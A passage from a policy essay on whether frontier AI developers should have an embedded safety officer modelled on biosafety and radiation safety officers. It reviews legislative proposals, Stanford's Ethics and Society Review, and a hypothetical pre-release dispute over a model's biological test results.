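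Ovadya and Whittlestone gave no reason for leaving the officer out. They were mainly asking what researchers should publish, and an officer who checks laboratories in person has little to inspect once a program is on the internet. AI companies now use powerful models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, so an internal safety officer would have more to oversee than in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that they had not checked whether the practices they listed did more good than harm in their original fields.

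By 2023, many specialists thought AI companies should check their own work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations about 50 safety practices. On average, 85% agreed with each practice, and 98% wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model. However, about a quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the company-wide system in which a safety officer would probably work.

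The same year, Hadshar's *An overview of standards in biosafety and biorisk* examined how biosafety rules arose and who followed them, based on about 40 hours of research. It cites an interview in which Paul Berg, the Asilomar organiser, recalled that companies followed the early NIH Guidelines more faithfully than almost any university, although the rules did not bind companies. Berg thought companies feared that their neighbours would picket and close a plant that ignored the rules.

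This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI companies will follow voluntary rules. But Hammond found that by 2006 most leading biotechnology companies had no committee registered with NIH. Berg may have been right about the early years, when the public was still frightened of the technology, or the companies may have been careful without registering.

The standard federal manual on laboratory biosafety has also attracted interest as a model for AI. It matches precautions to the danger of the microbe and the work, and recommends that laboratories keep reassessing the risk. An AI version could base a model's safeguards on what the model can do. However, the manual is only advice, and scientists can ignore it.

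Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred a model with legal force. Their 2023 paper treats the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing AI companies. The licence would cover research and development as well as release, but only for high-risk work. Government inspectors would enforce it, with continuing training and advice from outside experts. To show that such a system changes what scientists do, they report that the programme had prevented about 10 potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021. The lessons they summarise are more about the regulator than the responsible official inside each institution.

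Anderson-Samways and Acharya wrote when governments had "yet to decide" how to regulate AI. Several have since passed laws, so these early proposals are out of date in that respect.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

The clearest proposal for a mandatory officer is a British bill written by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. It would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. In the 2024 version published by UK Parliament, the officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. The company's annual strategic report would have to name the officer and describe their activities.

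Holmes told the Lords that the officer should be "conceived of not as a person but as a role" and need not be a burden (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). He reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025 with the officer still in it (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act 2025 including establishment of the AI Authority*). By July 2026, the new bill had not moved beyond its first reading (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*).

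The bill would apply to an accountancy firm that uses a chatbot as well as to a company that trains frontier models. Most firms would probably add the title to the job of someone who already handles data protection. At a frontier developer, the officer would have a demanding legal duty, but the clause that creates the post does not provide the means to carry it out, which a radiation safety officer has. The clause includes no power to stop a release and no protection from dismissal.

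Anthropic made a narrower proposal in 2025, for a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Each company would name a corporate officer primarily responsible for complying with its framework, and would describe how employees can raise concerns without retaliation. It would also have to confirm that it had carried out the framework before deploying a frontier model. The named officer resembles the responsible official for select agents, but the proposal does not mention government approval of the person.

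Outside graders have also started to look for such a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they have an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. It gave G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 25% on that item because G42's framework describes several related roles but no risk officer. A poor score may embarrass a company, but it has no legal effect.

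Other proposals would borrow the requirement that someone outside the laboratory approve the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as scientists do for certain high-risk biological experiments.

In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to give the government power to block or delay dangerous releases. Amodei compared this with the power to stop an unsafe aeroplane from taking off (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’*, 2026). Two bills introduced in the House in July would also let officials intervene in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong,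 explains what one of them, the FRONTIER Act, covers. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes the other.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent safety tests; the government could block or delay a release |
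| FRONTIER Act's rules for "large" developers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
| AI kill switch bill | Systems built with over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Technical means to shut a model down; up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order |

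These measures could exist alongside an embedded officer and would probably make the officer more useful, since a regulator with emergency powers needs someone inside the company to tell it when to use them.

A different approach is to use the existing biosafety system in AI governance. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends that people show biosafety certification or an equivalent assurance before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities. It also recommends a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology. Biosafety officers might then help decide who can use a model, but they would not oversee the company that built it.

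### Stanford's trial of committee review

Stanford University has tried committee review of AI research and published the results. Since 2020, its Ethics and Society Review has worked with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Researchers cannot receive an HAI grant until they complete the review, so the requirement is enforced through funding, as the NIH Guidelines are.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Applicants wrote a statement, usually about a page long, on how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. After HAI chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two professors from different fields read each one. The panel then either recommended funding or asked the researchers to respond to its concerns. It kept its first comments anonymous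 to protect relations between colleagues, which is much the same reason biosafety officers use committees.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for responses on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. HAI made the final decision on each grant, so the panel could not have stopped one on its own.

One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers and whether the software would neglect pupils who were likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups, and to consult experts in educational equity. Another group of researchers, who wanted to detect stress at work, promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper. Both are real concessions, although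 the effect of the second depends mostly on other people reading the papers and following the example.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the small-grant researchers, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. All of them would submit a project to the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that 58%, so the true share could be well under half. Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%, but that was only four of six people.

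In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One team had reconsidered its main research question and decided to focus on privacy. Six others were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to affect it. Another thought the panel's comments might have helped if data collection had not already been finished.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline measure of how the researchers thought about ethics before the review. A few researchers said they had applied partly because of the review, and those who didn't reply may have liked it less. The results show that researchers can tolerate a compulsory review and that some change their plans. Nobody has shown that the projects caused less harm as a result.

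Bernstein said he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by how willing the researchers were (Stanford Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*). By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding (Stanford HAI, 2024). The Stanford Daily reported that the organisers had begun extending it beyond HAI to other areas of engineering and technology. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required the review for proposals due in August 2026.

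In one later project, which bears directly on catastrophic risk, researchers wanted a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the review's template helped them realise that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel urged them to do more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, they decided that the available guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel, which then started to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

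The trial tested something like a biosafety committee, with no embedded officer to check what researchers did after they received the money. HAI reviews the projects again through annual reports, but the researchers write those reports themselves.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A biosafety officer can look up the risk group of dengue virus, and a radiation safety officer can measure a dose. But staff at an AI company may not know what a new model can do even after testing it. Ovadya and Whittlestone described two problems with restricting access to research, both of which would also make AI hazards hard to list. Two pieces of research that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together, and progress can be so gradual that no single step clearly crosses a line.

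Biology has faced similar uncertainty. NIH wrote its first rules on recombinant DNA before scientists knew how dangerous the work was. Hadshar notes that it relaxed them when the work turned out not to be particularly risky. Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the select agent programme because its list covers known pathogens but not those that scientists might engineer. They prefer the Canadian system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work on new engineered pathogens. Applicants must assess the risks themselves and plan how to control them.

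For AI, Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend the same combination of checklists and case-by-case assessment. But they concede that very uncertain risks may be impossible to assess reliably, in which case governments may need to slow or pause AI development until assessment methods improve. A safety officer would not solve that problem, and might hide it by signing assessments that are little better than guesses.

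The uncertainty also weakens stop-work authority, which is most useful when the officer can cite a specific rule. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), outside assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest people could disagree about that indefinitely. An officer would have a better chance of enforcing a narrow rule, such as a ban on releasing any model before its biological weapons test is complete, because she wouldn't need to know how dangerous the model is.

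### Leverage, money and speed

The NRC can refuse to let a hospital have radioactive material, but an AI company that already owns its chips needs no similar permission to train a model. A safety officer at the company therefore cannot invoke a licence when management ignores her. This objection is correct under present law, but Congress could create a licence or something close to one, as several of the 2026 proposals would.

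Penalties can also push companies to comply. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, while the kill switch bill would allow $20 million for each day that a company ignored a shutdown order. Those daily fines would add up to a year's revenue in 25 days for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill would cover, and in about 500 days for a company with $10 billion. The larger company might prefer to pay for a few days while it argued with the government, though that would put its reputation at serious risk.

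Lawmakers could also adopt the parts of a licence that protect the officer without adopting the rest. A law could require a developer to notify the government when its safety officer leaves, and to appoint a qualified replacement within 60 days, without requiring officials to approve any models.

The amount of money at stake is a more difficult problem. If a biosafety committee delays an experiment by a month, the scientist is annoyed but the university loses little. Stanford's reviewers had great influence over people who wanted grants of up to $75,000. All the projects they reviewed by late 2024 had some $67 million in funding combined, less than the cost of the computing power for a single system that the kill switch bill would cover. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers and investors, and executives who stand to lose that much will press reviewers much harder than a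 professor would.

AI developers are also less likely to be careful out of concern for their own safety. A virologist who skips a precaution may be the first to fall ill, but an unsafe model is more likely to harm people outside the company that released it.

AI companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. OpenAI shelved Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Berg also thought that biotechnology companies had more to spend on safety than universities and more to lose from an accident. In any case, heavy commercial pressure is a reason to protect the officer better, since advice might be enough if there were no pressure.

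Some people worry that AI development moves too fast for review. A biosafety committee may meet once a month, while an AI company can change a model many times between meetings. But the exchange between Stanford's panel and the researchers takes one to two weeks, and a commercial biosafety committee can aim to finish a review in six business days. A frontier developer that spends months training a model could fit in a review of that length if it planned ahead, although reviewing the model's test results would take longer than reading a one-page statement.

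Small updates are harder to deal with. A biologist must return to the committee before changing an approved experiment, but applying the same rule to every adjustment to a chatbot would be unworkable. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 14% of experts disagreed with treating updates like new models, among the highest levels of disagreement on any practice. An officer could sort the updates and send only the important ones to a committee, as the draft NIH policy would allow for low-risk biology. She could also stop something the same day, so the need for speed is partly a reason to have an officer as well as a committee.

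### Cover, qualifications and evidence

A company might appoint a safety officer mainly to reassure the public. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier research finding that compliance departments do not necessarily make a company more ethical and can serve as "window dressing". In their own survey, 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. This could be a sign of window dressing if the reason was that researchers could now say a panel had approved their projects, but the projects may also have improved.

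Critics have some reason to distrust AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counts at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks but notes that many of the measures are voluntary. It also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that developers have backslid on their commitments, and that companies which benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules alone.

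An officer with no power could make this worse, because executives could cite her presence as evidence that a release was safe even if she had argued against it. The remedy is to let outsiders see what she does. A company could be required to report each time it overruled her, as Braithwaite proposed for drug companies. Holmes's bill would at least make companies publish their officer's activities. If an officer at a frontier developer had recorded no objections in three years, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

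Qualified people are hard to find, and how hard depends on which companies need an officer. Holmes's bill would require one at every British business that uses AI, which would be impossible if the officer had to understand frontier models. A rule for frontier developers alone might cover one or two dozen companies, which would need a few dozen people, including deputies. That many candidates probably exist, even if most come from the leading developers.

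The shortage may be worse on the government's side. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the select agent programme's inspectors mostly have enough expertise, but doubted that governments could repeat this in AI, where they have struggled to hire. If governments can't, an officer who called the regulator would reach someone who couldn't judge whether she was right.

The last objection is that nobody knows how much good the older roles do. A biorisk expert told Hadshar that there often isn't good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk. A study of biosafety officers would face the same difficulties as a study of their credentials. If biosafety officers prevent few accidents, an AI company that copies them could spend money and delay useful products without becoming much safer.

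The evidence that these roles help is weak, but it doesn't show that they are useless, and some of their effects are visible. The select agent programme stopped particular experiments, and the Philadelphia hospital began to check every implant after the NRC and the VA intervened. But these examples mostly show what regulators achieved, whether or not the officer was good. Anyone who proposes an AI safety officer should expect to learn whether the role works by trying it. A company could record every warning the officer gives, how management responded, and whether later tests confirmed the warning. After a few years, an outsider could at least tell whether the warnings were accurate and whether anyone listened, which nobody can do for most biosafety officers.

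### A hypothetical: five days before a release

Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model on Monday. The Wednesday before, an evaluator finds that it explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible much better than the previous model did. Its score is just below the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards, but a software fault ended the test early, and a full repeat would take eight days. The head of product argues that the model has passed every other test and that a major customer has planned its own launch for the same Monday.

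**An adviser modelled on the biosafety officer.** The evaluator tells the officer, who reads the results that afternoon and recommends a delay but can't order one. If the company has also copied the biosafety committee, the officer can ask its members to meet before Monday. They approved the release on the assumption that the test would be complete, so the head of product now needs their approval again, as the scientist with the glowing dengue virus needed new approval before she moved on to mice. The members may well refuse, particularly if some of them work outside the company.

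If the company has copied only the officer's role, her advice goes to the executives who chose the release date. They might accept it, since a model that helped someone start an epidemic would ruin the company. But they could also justify releasing the model on time because its score was below the threshold. A duty to report problems within 30 days, like the one in the NIH Guidelines, would let the head of product wait until nearly four weeks after the release to report. The officer would have no duty to tell anyone outside the company.

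**An officer with the radiation officer's powers.** This version would need a new law and a regulator to enforce it. Suppose the law required developers to complete their biological tests before release. The officer could halt the release on Wednesday evening, and the head of product couldn't restart it by promising to run the test later. If the chief executive overruled her, the company would be breaking the law, and she could call the regulator, which would have four days to act before the release. The company would also struggle to replace her by Monday with someone more agreeable, because her successor would have to be qualified. If she falsely signed a statement that the test was complete, the regulator could bar her from the profession.

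Now suppose the law only forbids "unsafe" releases. She still has the authority to stop this one, but her evidence is an incomplete test with a score below the threshold. The chief executive may sincerely believe that she is wrong, and the regulator may agree with him. She also has to work with these people afterwards. NIST's safety staff were reluctant to use the same power because they feared harming their relationships with researchers, even though far less money was at stake. If she stops the release and the repeated test finds nothing, the model comes out at least three days late, and her colleagues will remember it the next time she raises a concern.

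The safety officer's powers are also useless if she doesn't hear about the result, as happened with the officer in Philadelphia. A law that copied the hospital rules exactly would allow the evaluator to tell only the head of product.

**A role that rests on company policy.** The policy requires both the officer and the chief executive to approve a risk assessment before release, so the officer routinely receives the result. On Thursday she refuses to approve the assessment, which holds up the release for as long as she keeps her post and the policy stays in force. The chief executive argues that a rival's model can already answer most of the same questions, so releasing their own would add little danger. She replies that nobody has tested the rival's model on the new questions either.

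A safety officer who is a founder with friends on the board may win the argument by Friday, but if she is an employee appointed by the chief executive, he can replace her or ask the board to amend the policy over the weekend. In California, SB 53 would protect her if she reported a danger or a breach to the attorney general, but it would not let the attorney general delay the model's release while the evaluators repeat the test. The eight days needed to repeat it end on the Thursday of the following week, three days after customers start using the model.
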